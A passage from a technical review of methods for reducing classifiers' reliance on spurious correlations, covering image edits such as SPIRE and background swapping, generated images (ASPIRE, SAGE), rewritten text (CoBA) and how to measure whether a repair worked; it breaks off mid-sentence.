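*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists the sizes of the four groups in its example dataset, Waterbirds. We can use these sizes to calculate how many images are needed to bring every group up to 3,498.

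| Source and background | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Original, land | 3,498 | 56 |
| Original, water | 184 | 1,057 |
| Added, land | 0 | 3,442 |
| Added, water | 3,314 | 2,441 |

Across the original and added images combined, the background doesn't predict the type of bird. But a model that can distinguish added images from originals can correctly classify every added bird on land as a waterbird. On water, 85% of the original birds are waterbirds, while 58% of the added ones are landbirds.

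Qraitem and colleagues train the model on balanced synthetic images first and then on real photographs. This gave better worst-group accuracy than training on both at once, although the model may relearn the spurious association in the second stage. Their images came from a generator, whereas SPIRE edits images with grey boxes, so the benefit may not be the same size for SPIRE.

Another solution is to edit every training image. Roder and Schweighofer's method, AutoBackSwap, cuts the main object out of each photograph, fills the hole, and pastes the object onto a background from a photograph of a randomly chosen class. The classifier trains only on these composites, so signs of editing carry no information about the label. The method also works when no photograph in the data breaks the association, because it can put a waterbird on land even if the dataset has no such picture. It doesn't need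 outlines for the whole dataset. For Waterbirds, people marked the bird on a coarse grid in 287 photographs, and a small network learned to find it in the rest. However, the classifier never trains on an unedited photograph, and some birds end up in implausible places.

### Choosing how to fill the gap

Plumb and colleagues compared two ways of editing training images: in-painting, which looks more natural, and covering with a grey box. They tested one pair of objects, bottles and people, with $p = 0.95$. They also compared retraining only the network's last layer with retraining all of it. The table gives the accuracy on balanced data over eight runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

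| | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Grey box | 70.4% (1.7) | 69.4% (1.3) |
| In-painting | 70.2% (1.3) | 68.2% (1.4) |

When only the last layer is retrained, the two fills perform about equally well. Grey boxes are simpler and faster, which is reason enough to use them, but these results are little evidence that they work better. The results also come from a single small network and were published in 2022.

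More recently, Roder and Schweighofer found a similar result on Waterbirds, where in-painting beat simpler fills by only about two percentage points of worst-group accuracy. Scrambled pixels and the image's average colour came close behind, while a constant colour and random noise did worst. The size of the cut mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply if parts of the bird were left in the background, but only slightly if the cut also removed some background. It is therefore safer to remove too much than too little, as long as the edit doesn't cover the object that the photograph is meant to keep.

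In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021) remove the main object from an image by filling a rectangle, because a fill that follows the object's outline would leave its shape behind. They then train the model to give the object's class a low probability in the edited image. They tried several fills on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, and tested on photographs whose backgrounds came from a different class. When each object had a background from the next class on the list, a model trained without augmentation scored 47.5%, compared with 48.8% for grey fills and 50.0% for fills from a generative in-painting network.

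One fill, which covers the object with repeated tiles of the surrounding background, made the model worse. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, at 81.9% compared with 82.0%, but it fell from 71.0% to 58.8% on test images that combined an object with the background of another photograph from the same class. Those test images also appear to use tiled backgrounds. In training, tiles had always meant that the object was gone, so the model probably learned to treat this mark of editing as a sign that the object was absent. Chang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits both results.

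In-painting can introduce errors and biases of its own. Shetty and colleagues found that removing random objects reduced the accuracy of a model that labels every pixel of a scene, because the in-painting network handled beds, sofas and other large objects badly. The standard score for the task, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, fell from 0.377 to 0.320. Favoring smaller objects for removal brought it back up to 0.379. When the edits change people, the in-painting model may add social biases from its own training data, so *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (2024) proposes filtering the edited images.

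### Which layers to retrain, and how much to add

In their experiment on all of COCO, Plumb and colleagues retrained only the last layer. That layer has a separate set of weights for each type of object, so they could repair the tie classifier without changing the racket classifier. When an object had more than one spurious companion, as ties did with people and cats, they combined the edited photographs for all of them and retrained the object's weights once.

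Retraining only the last layer may also limit what the model can learn from the marks of editing. The last layer only weights and adds up features that earlier layers have computed. It can lower the weight on "person", but it can't easily make a person count in favour of a racket when the image has no box and against one when it does, unless an earlier layer already responds to that combination. This may be part of why retraining the whole network did slightly worse, although Plumb and colleagues don't test this. But if the network has no good feature for a racket on its own, retraining the last layer won't create one.

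Adding the full $\delta$ can harm accuracy on ordinary photographs, so for COCO, Plumb and colleagues multiplied it by a factor between 0.1 and 1, tuned separately for each association. To choose the factors, they trained on half of the training data and measured performance on the other half, because a smaller sample would have had too few photographs in the rare splits. Even a small factor greatly reduces the imbalance. In the original data, a racket is about 84 times as common in photographs with people as in those without. Adding a tenth of the edited photographs would cut that ratio to about nine, and adding half would cut it to about two.

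All of these edits need an outline of the object. Where there are only labels for whether a person is present, Plumb and colleagues edit the network's internal numbers instead of the photograph. They take the list of numbers $r$ that the last layer receives and fit a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict from it whether the photograph contains a person. To "remove" the person, they repeat the step

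$$r \leftarrow r - 0.1\,w$$

until the predicted probability of a person falls below 0.0001. To add a person, they step in the opposite direction. This leaves no grey boxes, but it changes only the most obvious trace of the person, and the remaining numbers may still reveal that someone was there. It may also leave a mark of its own, since few real photographs would produce such extreme probabilities.

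## Measuring whether the repair worked

A successful repair can lower a model's accuracy on the ordinary test set. In COCO, the presence of a person helps predict the presence of a racket, so a classifier that stops using that clue should lose a little accuracy on a test set with the same proportions. A repair that changed nothing would therefore look better if judged by ordinary test accuracy alone.

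Accuracy on ordinary held-out data can also be badly misleading for the model that needs repair. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell dark squares from bright ones. In their training images, 98% of the dark squares were on a bright background and 98% of the bright squares were on a dark one. The network correctly classified 97.5% of held-out images with the same proportions, but only 51.1% of images in a test set where all four combinations were equally common, which is close to chance.

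### Scores for each split

The remedy is to measure accuracy separately on Both, Just Main, Just Spurious and Neither. If $a_g$ is the accuracy on split $g$, and $w_g$ is that split's share of some other collection, the accuracy to expect on that collection is

$$\sum_g w_g\,a_g$$

Balanced accuracy weights each split by its share of the balanced distribution. When half of the photographs contain Main, each share is a quarter, so balanced accuracy is the plain average of the four figures. This assumes that the photographs within each split would be similar in a new collection, but rackets without people could be easier or harder to spot there than in the test set.

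Balanced accuracy is of little use when Main is rare. For rackets it is 98.7%, but a program that always answered "no racket" would score 97%. Plumb and colleagues therefore use average precision for most of COCO. The classifier gives each photograph a score, and photographs that score above a threshold get a yes. Recall is the share of photographs with a racket that get a yes, and precision is the share of yeses that are correct.

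Let $r_B$ and $r_M$ be the shares of Both and Just Main that get a yes, and let $h_S$ and $h_N$ be the shares of Just Spurious and Neither that wrongly get one. If a share $\pi$ of all photographs contains Main, then on the balanced distribution

$$\text{recall} = \frac{r_B + r_M}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(r_B + r_M)}{\pi\,(r_B + r_M) + (1-\pi)(h_S + h_N)}$$

The racket classifier's published accuracies imply a recall of about 64% and a precision of about 89%. A lower threshold would find more rackets but also raise more false alarms. Balanced average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, so it doesn't depend on any one threshold. It reaches 100% only if every photograph with a racket scores higher than every photograph without one.

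The two gaps measure how much the model's accuracy depends on Spurious. The recall gap is the accuracy on Both minus the accuracy on Just Main, which is 45.4 percentage points for rackets. The hallucination gap is the accuracy on Neither minus the accuracy on Just Spurious, which is only 0.5 points. Even this small gap matters, because Just Spurious makes up half of COCO, and about 40% of the classifier's errors on COCO are rackets it reports in photographs of people without one. Plumb and colleagues therefore report changes in the gaps relative to their original sizes. For a negative association, both gaps should be negative, since Spurious then makes the model less likely to report Main.

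A gap also depends on the threshold. A classifier that predicts "no" for almost every image has a small recall gap, because it finds few rackets of any kind. For rare objects, Plumb and colleagues therefore plot the absolute size of each gap against recall and take the area under the curve. They call the results the average recall gap and the average hallucination gap.

Other researchers often report worst-group accuracy instead. It is harder to game than a gap, but it is noisy because it is the lowest of several estimates. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on all four splits and each split had 30 test photographs, the lowest of the four measured accuracies would average about 72%.

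Small groups cause even more trouble when researchers use them to choose between versions of a repair. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the rare groups had two validation images each. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so a single image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. Some repairs did better with inaccurate group labels than with correct ones, which Delzer and Bender attribute to this unreliable way of choosing versions.

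### How a useless repair can close a gap

A repair can shrink the accuracy gap between splits by making the better split worse. Plumb and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a method lowers accuracy on the better splits until it matches the others. The invented numbers below are for a task where half of the photographs contain Main.

| | Before | Useless repair | Useful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
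| Both | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| Just Main | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Just Spurious | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| Neither | 95% | 80% | 93% |
| Recall gap (points) | 40 | 0 | 15 |
| Hallucination gap (points) | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.75% | 65% | 84% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The useless repair gets a perfect score on the gaps alone, even though it finds no more objects in Just Main and misses 40 percentage points more of them in Both. The damage shows up in balanced accuracy, which falls by almost 14 points, but not in worst-group accuracy, which stays the same.

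The useful repair also loses some accuracy on Both and Neither, which is normal because the model no longer uses a clue that helped it there. The repair is worthwhile if it gains more on the other two splits than it loses on these.

Balanced accuracy isn't enough by itself either. A model could improve by the same amount on all four splits, perhaps because it trained for longer, and still rely on Spurious as much as before. The average can also rise while the weakest group gets worse. When Delzer and Bender tried to repair a hair-colour classifier by retraining its last layer on groups of equal size, average accuracy over the groups rose from 72.7% to 73.1%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 38.2% to 35.8%.

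### Why the test photographs should be unedited

Hiding people again would not fairly test SPIRE's repair, because the classifier was trained on images edited the same way. The flip rate could fall even if the classifier still missed rackets in ordinary photographs without people.

Plumb and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy, average precision and the gaps from unedited photographs, except in the skin lesion experiment, because too few malignant lesions had a sticker. They use edited images only as a secondary check, and exclude any kind of edit used to train the model. For example, they test a model trained with grey boxes on in-painted images.

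Unedited photographs with and without Spurious also differ in other ways. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a benchmark on which CLIP's errors had been attributed mainly to unusual backgrounds, and traced many of them to viewpoint, object size and confusion between similar classes. Because of such differences, even a perfect repair may not bring the gap to zero. Comparing a model before and after repair on the same photographs keeps these differences constant, so the change in the gap is better evidence that the repair worked than the size of the gap.

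### Controlled pairs of objects

Plumb and colleagues ran their controlled comparison on the eight of their 13 pairs for which an ordinary model relied on Spurious. Each training set had 2,000 photographs, and each split had at least 100 test photographs. The share of photographs with Spurious that also contain Main, $p$, ranged from 0.025 to 0.975. They averaged the results over eight runs per pair.

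The SPIRE paper compares its method with five earlier ones. Right for the Right Reasons and CDEP penalise a model for using parts of an image that someone has marked as irrelevant. Gradient Supervision adds copies of images with Main removed and applies a training penalty based on the original and edited versions. Shetty and colleagues' method removes objects from images at random. Feature Splitting assigns half of the network's features to objects in their usual context and half to objects outside it.

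SPIRE produced the most accurate models on balanced data when the association was strong, with $p$ at 0.8 or above or at 0.2 or below. At 0.4 and 0.6, no method made much difference, probably because associations that weak do little harm. Most of the earlier methods helped when $p$ was at least 0.9. When $p$ was below 0.5, so that Spurious indicated Main was absent, only Feature Splitting among those five helped, and only mildly.

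The problem in the invented table occurs in practice with Random removal and Gradient Supervision, the only earlier methods that shrank the gaps substantially. They lowered balanced accuracy when $p$ was below 0.9. SPIRE's results look more like a useful repair. For positive associations, it lost some accuracy on Both and gained some on Just Main, and for negative associations the reverse happened.

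The results of the secondary check, which used edited images, mostly matched those of the primary check. SPIRE improved results on almost every kind of in-painting test, while each earlier method clearly failed at least one. For instance, when Main was removed from a photograph in Both, models repaired with any method except random removal and SPIRE were less likely than the original model to change their answer.

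Plumb and colleagues' tuning may have put the earlier methods at a disadvantage. They chose the settings for every method on one pair, bottles and people, with $p = 0.95$. Four of the five earlier methods have a numerical weight to set, and the best value for a strong positive association may work poorly for a negative one. For SPIRE, they only had to choose how to fill the gap and which layers to retrain.

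### All of COCO, and two harder collections

In the full dataset, Plumb and colleagues repaired all 29 pairs from their search at once. Of the earlier methods, they compared SPIRE only with Feature Splitting, because it had the best average balanced accuracy. The table gives average precision in percent, as a mean where there are several object types or pairs. The last column gives the standard deviation of SPIRE's change across runs (sixteen for runways and eight for everything else).

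| Test | Before repair | SPIRE | Feature Splitting | Spread of SPIRE's change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original proportions | 64.1 | 63.7 | 62.5 | 0.1 |
| COCO, balanced for each of the 29 pairs | 46.2 | 47.3 | 44.7 | 0.5 |
| UnRel | 38.9 | 41.3 | 39.6 | 1.3 |
| SpatialSense | 20.3 | 20.7 | 18.6 | 0.5 |
| Rackets alone, original proportions | 93.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 0.4 |
| Rackets alone, balanced | 79.9 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 1.3 |
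| Runway or street, original proportions | 95.0 | 92.8 | 93.7 | 1.6 |
| Runway or street, balanced | 48.9 | 83.2 | 47.8 | 7.3 |

Across the 29 pairs, SPIRE raised balanced average precision by 1.1 points and lowered ordinary average precision by 0.4. The gain is small, but the randomness of retraining doesn't explain it, since the standard error of the mean over eight runs is only about 0.2 points. That standard error doesn't include the uncertainty from test splits that may hold as few as 30 photographs. Balanced average precision rose for 21 of the 29 pairs, but not for the other eight.

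The gaps changed more, with the average recall gap shrinking by 14.2% and the average hallucination gap by 28.1%. The medians are similar (14.5% and 27.3%), so a few extreme pairs aren't responsible. Still, a 14.2% reduction would only bring a recall gap of 40 points down to about 34. The recall gap shrank for 24 of the 29 pairs. Plumb and colleagues don't make clear whether the hallucination gap also shrank for 24 or for all 29.

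The standard example, rackets and people, is a weak case for the repair. The average recall gap fell by about 31% and the average hallucination gap by about a quarter, but balanced average precision rose by only 0.6 points. With a standard deviation of 1.3 over eight runs, that is hard to distinguish from no change. Feature Splitting did equally well when applied to this pair alone, but made results worse when applied to all 29 pairs. Plumb and colleagues suggest that splitting the features into two halves makes less sense as the number of associations grows.

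Balanced tests for known pairs cannot show whether a model has switched to another cue. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, warn that a model may start relying on new spurious associations while it loses the ones that researchers are measuring. UnRel and SpatialSense, two collections of photographs showing objects in unusual contexts, provide a partial check. Plumb and colleagues tested the repaired classifiers on them without further training, for the object types that were Main in one of the 29 pairs.

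On UnRel, SPIRE's gain of 2.4 points is about five standard errors. Its gain of 0.4 points on SpatialSense is about two, so it may be real but hardly matters in practice. Still, any gain here is of some interest because SPIRE used no new photographs. Plumb and colleagues cite a large 2020 review by Taori and colleagues, which found that among methods meant to make image models robust in general, only training on far more data helped consistently.

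The runway classifier improved far more than any of these. Its balanced average precision rose by 34.3 points, its average recall gap shrank by 82.1%, and its average hallucination gap shrank by 75.5%. Its score on the original proportions fell by 2.2 points. But this is a single task with two classes and one strong association, and the results varied a good deal between runs.

The baseline runway classifier's balanced score, measured with airplanes no longer informative, was 46 points below its original score, and the repair recovered about three-quarters of that loss. The baseline racket classifier lost 14 points when people were no longer informative, and the repair recovered about 4% of that. Some of each loss may be due to harder photographs, which rebalancing can't fix. Runways also fill much of a photograph, while rackets are small, so a network may have more visual evidence left to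 use when it stops relying on airplanes. Plumb and colleagues don't test this explanation.

### Larger and newer vision models

All of these results come from ResNet-18, in work first published in 2021. No replication of SPIRE on a larger or more recent model appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Research on other repairs has also mostly used small networks. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study, which doesn't include SPIRE, used ResNet-18. For images, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used ResNet-50, and so did *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), except on handwritten digits, where it used a smaller network.

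Researchers have found the same gaps in larger models. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) sorted photographs into the four splits and asked multimodal language models whether an object was present. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, recognised 88.0% of objects with the cue present and 67.6% without it. These figures overstate the typical effect because they use the cue with the largest gap for each object, from a list that began with 32 candidates. Asking the models to reason first helped only slightly in some cases, and telling them about the misleading cue made no meaningful difference. The researchers did not try rebalancing the training data.

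*ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. It kept 50 COCO photographs and the correct answers the same but changed the objects in the questions. The new objects were either present but out of place, or absent but typical of the scene. GPT-5's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 100 to about 61. The researchers then built a larger benchmark of such questions and trained Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 600 similar examples. Its scores improved on this benchmark and on two others.

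That is the closest recent parallel to SPIRE's repair, and it suggests that a little well-chosen data can help a much larger model. But the new benchmark contains only misleading cases, so a better score doesn't show that a gap between ordinary and misleading cases has closed. Its questions about objects that are present are also more often about small ones, which are harder to see in any setting.

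Increasing model size alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models similar to CLIP, with up to 3.6 billion parameters. In one test, the models had to identify a car's type when both the background and a nearby object could mislead them. On this test, the rank correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was 0.05, compared with 0.68 between size and ImageNet accuracy. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

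The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.41, and models trained on carefully filtered data tended to do better than those trained on unfiltered data. This supports changing the data only indirectly, because Sarridis and colleagues compared finished models and did not repair any. SPIRE's rebalancing would also be much harder for such models. It requires knowing which objects appear in each training image, and these models' training sets contain up to 12.8 billion images and captions, mostly collected from the web.

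## Repair with generated images, rewritten text and reweighted data

SPIRE's main repair requires an outline of every person and racket, which few image datasets include and text doesn't have. Other repairs need less annotation. Some edit the numbers inside the network, some add generated images or sentences, and some change how much each existing example counts in training.

### Editing without outlines

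Plumb and colleagues tested two variants of SPIRE that don't use object outlines. The first, SPIRE-R, needs only a label for whether each photograph contains a person. It shifts $r$, the inputs to the network's last layer, along the weights $w$ of a linear "person" classifier.

The last layer scores a photograph for rackets as $v \cdot r + c$, where $v$ is its list of weights for rackets and $c$ is a constant. Subtracting $t$ times $w$ from $r$ changes that score by

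$$v \cdot (r - t\,w) - v \cdot r = -t\,(v \cdot w)$$

The edited copy has the same racket label as the original, so training on both favours weights $w$ for which $v \cdot w$ is close to zero, where $v$ is the "person" direction. Moving along $v$ then has little effect on the racket score.

This direction may represent more than people. Nearly every racket in COCO appears with a person, so a classifier that predicts people may give some weight to the racket, and removing the person would then also remove part of the evidence for the racket. The second variant, SPIRE-EM, avoids this by editing the image, using an outside model to locate the object. For the skin-lesion photographs, that model was the colour-based procedure that finds most of the stickers.

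The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over eight runs.

| Task and repair | Original proportions | Balanced | Change in average recall gap | Change in average hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rackets, no repair | 93.9 | 79.9 | – | – |
| Rackets, SPIRE with outlines | 92.9 | 80.5 | −31.3% | −27.3% |
| Rackets, SPIRE-R | 94.0 | 81.0 | −9.1% | −44.9% |
| Skin lesions, no repair | 78.3 | 71.0 | – | – |
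| Skin lesions, SPIRE-EM | 78.8 | 76.4 | −20.5% | −39.0% |
| Skin lesions, Feature Splitting | 70.7 | 68.0 | −31.3% | −61.0% |

On rackets, SPIRE-R was about as accurate as the version with outlines. Its gain of 1.1 points on balanced data is a little under two standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but it didn't reduce accuracy on data with the original proportions. It shrank the recall gap much less, perhaps because the shift also weakens the evidence for rackets, but Plumb and colleagues don't test that explanation.

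The skin-lesion result looks better, with a gain of 5.4 points on balanced data, but the test is weaker. Few malignant lesions in the dataset have a sticker, so Plumb and colleagues had to use edited images to estimate accuracy on such lesions. They acknowledge that this may have affected the balanced score and the recall gap. The model had probably trained on similar edits, which would make the test easier.

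They argue that the other two measures still show an improvement. But precision on the original proportions rose by only 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.9, which is not evidence of improvement. The hallucination gap did shrink, but Feature Splitting shrank it even more while making the classifier worse. So most of the case for SPIRE-EM depends on the edited test images.

### Generating images that break the association

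An image generator can produce images that the dataset lacks, such as a dog sled without dogs. Asking for one directly often fails, because the generator has learned the same association. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, usually includes dogs when prompted for a dog sled, and often does so even when the prompt excludes them.

ASPIRE therefore looks for the feature first, starting from a trained classifier and its training images. It randomly samples images that the classifier gets right, since these are likely to contain the spurious feature. (The paper's introduction describes a sample of misclassified images instead.) A captioning model describes each image. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then lists the objects and background in the caption, leaving out the class itself, and suggests a contrasting background, such as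 desert for snow.

The next step resembles SPIRE's test of reliance but needs no annotations. One model locates each listed object, a second outlines it, and a third removes it and fills in the gap. An image editor replaces the background. If an edit makes the classifier's answer wrong, ASPIRE treats the removed object or background as a possible spurious feature. For each class, it keeps the three features whose removal causes the most errors. For swimming caps, these included people and pools.

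ASPIRE then uses the edited images to adapt Stable Diffusion to generate the class without the suspected spurious features. It uses textual inversion, which adjusts only the generator's internal representation of one word, here the class name. ASPIRE then retrains the classifier on the generated images together with the original ones.

None of these steps checks whether a generated image really lacks the suspected feature or still shows the class. Ghosh and colleagues do screen the images for offensive content, and they acknowledge that poor edits can lead to poor images. The method also has no human judge, so it could remove a feature that is relevant to the task.

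Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, use a method that never identifies the spurious feature. They embed the training images with CLIP and cluster them within each class, expecting photographs with the same background or other obvious cue to end up together. They give each cluster a made-up word and fine-tune Stable Diffusion on prompts that combine the class name with that word, so that the word comes to stand for whatever the cluster's images share.

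SAGE generates mostly from the rare clusters. It first merges clusters whose words have come to mean nearly the same thing, because a common type of image split over several small clusters would otherwise look rare. If a merged group $G$ contains $N(G)$ training images, its share of the generated images is

$$P(G) = \frac{1/N(G)}{\sum_{G'} 1/N(G')}$$

With three groups of 1,000, 200 and 25 images, 87% of the generated images would come from the smallest group. On Waterbirds, two clusters of only 25 images each showed birds on the "wrong" background, which are the kind of images SAGE needs. But a small cluster may instead contain birds in an unusual pose or light, and SAGE would generate just as many images from it.

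Luo and colleagues measured how well the clusters match the spurious feature using purity, the share of images in a cluster that have the cluster's most common background or other spurious attribute. Purity was 93.7% on Waterbirds, but by their counts, putting all the birds of a class in a single cluster would already give 86%. The result on CelebA, where the attribute is gender, is much stronger evidence, because purity was 98.2% and the same baseline is 58%.

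SAGE also makes a second, smaller set of images, with the same number from every merged group. It uses this set for deep feature reweighting, a method from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson that freezes the network and retrains only its last layer on balanced groups. Normally, someone has to label real images by group to build such a set.

### How much the generated images contribute

The table combines results from both papers, as worst-group accuracy in percent. Both used small image classifiers.

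| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in ASPIRE's experiments | 74.4 | 43.4 | No |
| ASPIRE's images added | 78.7 | 50.5 | No |
| Ordinary, in SAGE's experiments | 73.2 | 44.6 | No |
| Images from unmodified Stable Diffusion added | 70.5 | 44.1 | No |
| SAGE's images added | 77.5 | 49.8 | No |
| SAGE's images added, last layer retrained on generated groups | 89.5 | 85.7 | No |
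| ASPIRE's images added, last layer retrained on real groups | 85.3 | 85.5 | Yes |
| Last layer retrained on real groups, no generated images | 92.9 | 88.3 | Yes |

When the two methods only add images to the training set, they have nearly the same effect, raising worst-group accuracy by four to seven points. Adding images from unmodified Stable Diffusion makes no difference or does harm, so it matters which images are generated. But most of SAGE's gain comes from retraining the last layer, which accounts for 12 of the 16 points on Waterbirds and 36 of the 41 on CelebA.

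Luo and colleagues also retrained the last layer on generated groups without adding any images to the main training set. The best version reached 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA. They got only 62.8% on CelebA with real labelled groups, but this comparison unfairly favours the generated images. They retrained on a single random selection of the real images, whereas the original method averages over several and has a published result of 88.3% on CelebA.

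The more practical difficulty is that the settings seem hard to choose well without some labelled examples of the rare groups. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.1% with 8 generated images per merged group, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. The threshold for merging clusters also differed between datasets.

ASPIRE's largest gain is on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes with strong spurious cues and no training images that contradict them. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 12.6% to 50.1%, but these figures need some caution. Ghosh and colleagues describe worst-group accuracy as accuracy on the test images that lack the cues, which make up half of their test set. By that definition, the original classifier's average accuracy could be at most 56.3%, even if it classified every other image correctly, yet they report 74.3%. They must have calculated one of the two measures differently,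 perhaps by taking the worst single class, which would have only 25 images without the cues.

Averaged over four datasets and all the training methods, ASPIRE's full pipeline reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%. When steps were left out one at a time, accuracy fell to 65.8% if the classifier trained on the edited images without any generated ones, 66.4% without the search for spurious backgrounds, and 70.7% without the search for spurious objects. The paper's text swaps the last two results. The search for spurious objects may have had a small effect because three of the four datasets don't have a spurious object to remove.

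ASPIRE's images help less when another repair is already in use. Adding them raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 91.4% to 92.8% with group distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight to whichever labelled group currently has the highest loss. With last-layer retraining, the images raised accuracy from 81.7% to 85.3%, but the original version of that method reached 92.9% without generated images.

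### Rewriting text so that a word stops predicting the label

For text, a language model can replace the image generator. If most reviews that mention pizza are positive, a useful new example would mention pizza but criticise it. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generates such examples, allowing more rewording than a minimal edit would.

CoBA first has a language model break a text into short statements, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. "I love this place and the pizza tastes fresh" might become (I, love, this place) and (the pizza, tastes, fresh). To separate the words that determine the label from those that merely accompany it, CoBA trains several classifiers and uses explanation methods to list the words that matter most to each. It treats words that most of the classifiers rely on as principal and words that only a minority rely on as spurious.

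The language model changes the statements that contain principal words so that the label reverses, and leaves those with spurious words unchanged. CoBA shuffles the remaining statements, drops a few, and has the language model write a new text from the result.

The vote is the weakest part of this design because classifiers trained on the same data can easily learn the same spurious association, which the vote would then count as principal. For example, BERT and RoBERTa both rely on negative words to predict contradiction in MNLI. CoBA would treat such words as principal and might reverse labels by adding or deleting negations, which would strengthen the association.

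In Jin and colleagues' experiments, CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 95.4% on IMDB and from 82.4% to 91.1% on MNLI. The MNLI gain of almost nine points is surprisingly large. It puts BERT well above the roughly 87% that RoBERTa, a stronger model, reached in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, so it would be good to see someone else reproduce the result.

Accuracy on held-back data is also a poor measure of reliance on spurious associations, for the same reasons as with images. A better test uses reviews that people have edited to reverse the sentiment. BERT's accuracy on these rose from 52.3% to 87.2%, although AutoCAD, an earlier method that makes smaller edits, reached 86.1%. On sentence pairs edited in the same way, the two methods reached 75.8% and 75.6%, respectively.

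Much of CoBA's benefit may come from adding varied text. When Jin and colleagues trained on IMDB and tested on SST-2, the AUC was 63.2% without augmentation, 83.2% with CoBA and 83.0% with AugGPT, which rewords texts without trying to break any association. On Yelp reviews, CoBA's lead over AugGPT was somewhat larger (74.0% to 71.6%). Replacing the vote with a language model's own choice of words changed BERT's accuracy by at most one point. Jin and colleagues didn't extensively evaluate the accuracy of the rewrites, so it isn't clear how many have the wrong label.

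### Why counterfactual text can fail to generalise

Before language models could do this work, researchers paid people to make small edits that reversed a text's label. They expected a model trained on both versions to learn which words matter, but the method didn't work reliably. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that the edited examples improved accuracy on other datasets no more than a similar number of ordinary examples did, and could make models less robust on difficult test sets.

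*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives a convincing explanation of why such data can fail to help. In one example, the premise says that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating pizza, and the hypothesis "the two children are eating" follows from it. Changing "eating" to "drinking" produces a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three". If the editors only ever change the verb, the number stays the same in both versions while the label changes. A model trained on the pair learns to rely on the verb and ignore the number.

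A small linear model makes the effect exact. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two features that both legitimately indicate it, with averages of $y\mu_1$ and $y\mu_2$. Each edit reverses $x_1$ and the label but leaves $x_2$ alone. Over equal numbers of original and edited examples, the link between $x_2$ and the label is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_2\,y] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu_2) = 0$$

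The edits are meant to make the model drop spurious features. But the model can't distinguish a spurious feature from a good one that was left unedited, so it drops both. Joshi and He show that such a model can perform worse than one trained without any edits if the edited features carry too little of the information.

To test this on real text, they sorted human edits of SNLI pairs by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The table gives accuracy in percent on each type of edit.

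| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed numbers | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Training on one kind of edit improved results on that kind and worsened them on the others shown here. Training on insertions, for example, lowered the score on negation by 14 points. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested.

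Joshi and He also found that the human edits strengthened SNLI's associations between shared words and entailment and between negative words and contradiction. People who need to reverse a label quickly are likely to add "not", so a repair can worsen the associations it is meant to remove.

The remedy is to make the edits more varied. When Joshi and He included more types of edit in a training set of fixed size, RoBERTa did better on MNLI. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make looser changes to film reviews. Training on these gave better accuracy than training on human edits on most datasets from other sources, though human edits worked better when the test set was also made of human edits. CoBA's looser rewriting also adds variety, which may be why it does well despite a doubtful way of choosing words.

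### Reweighting existing examples

Ravuru and Srivastava repair the model with examples already in the dataset, and use GPT-4o's edits for testing, not training. Each UNMASK predicate is true or false for any text, so combining it with the labels divides the training data into groups with no extra work. A predicate about negative words and MNLI's three labels give six groups, such as contradictions without a negative word. Ravuru and Srivastava cut the groups for each predicate to equal size, then pool the remaining examples across predicates.

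The simplest use of these groups is to retrain the last layer on them. Another is a product of experts, which changes the training of the whole network. A small auxiliary model sees only which predicates are true and predicts the label from them. Training then combines its prediction with that of the main model:

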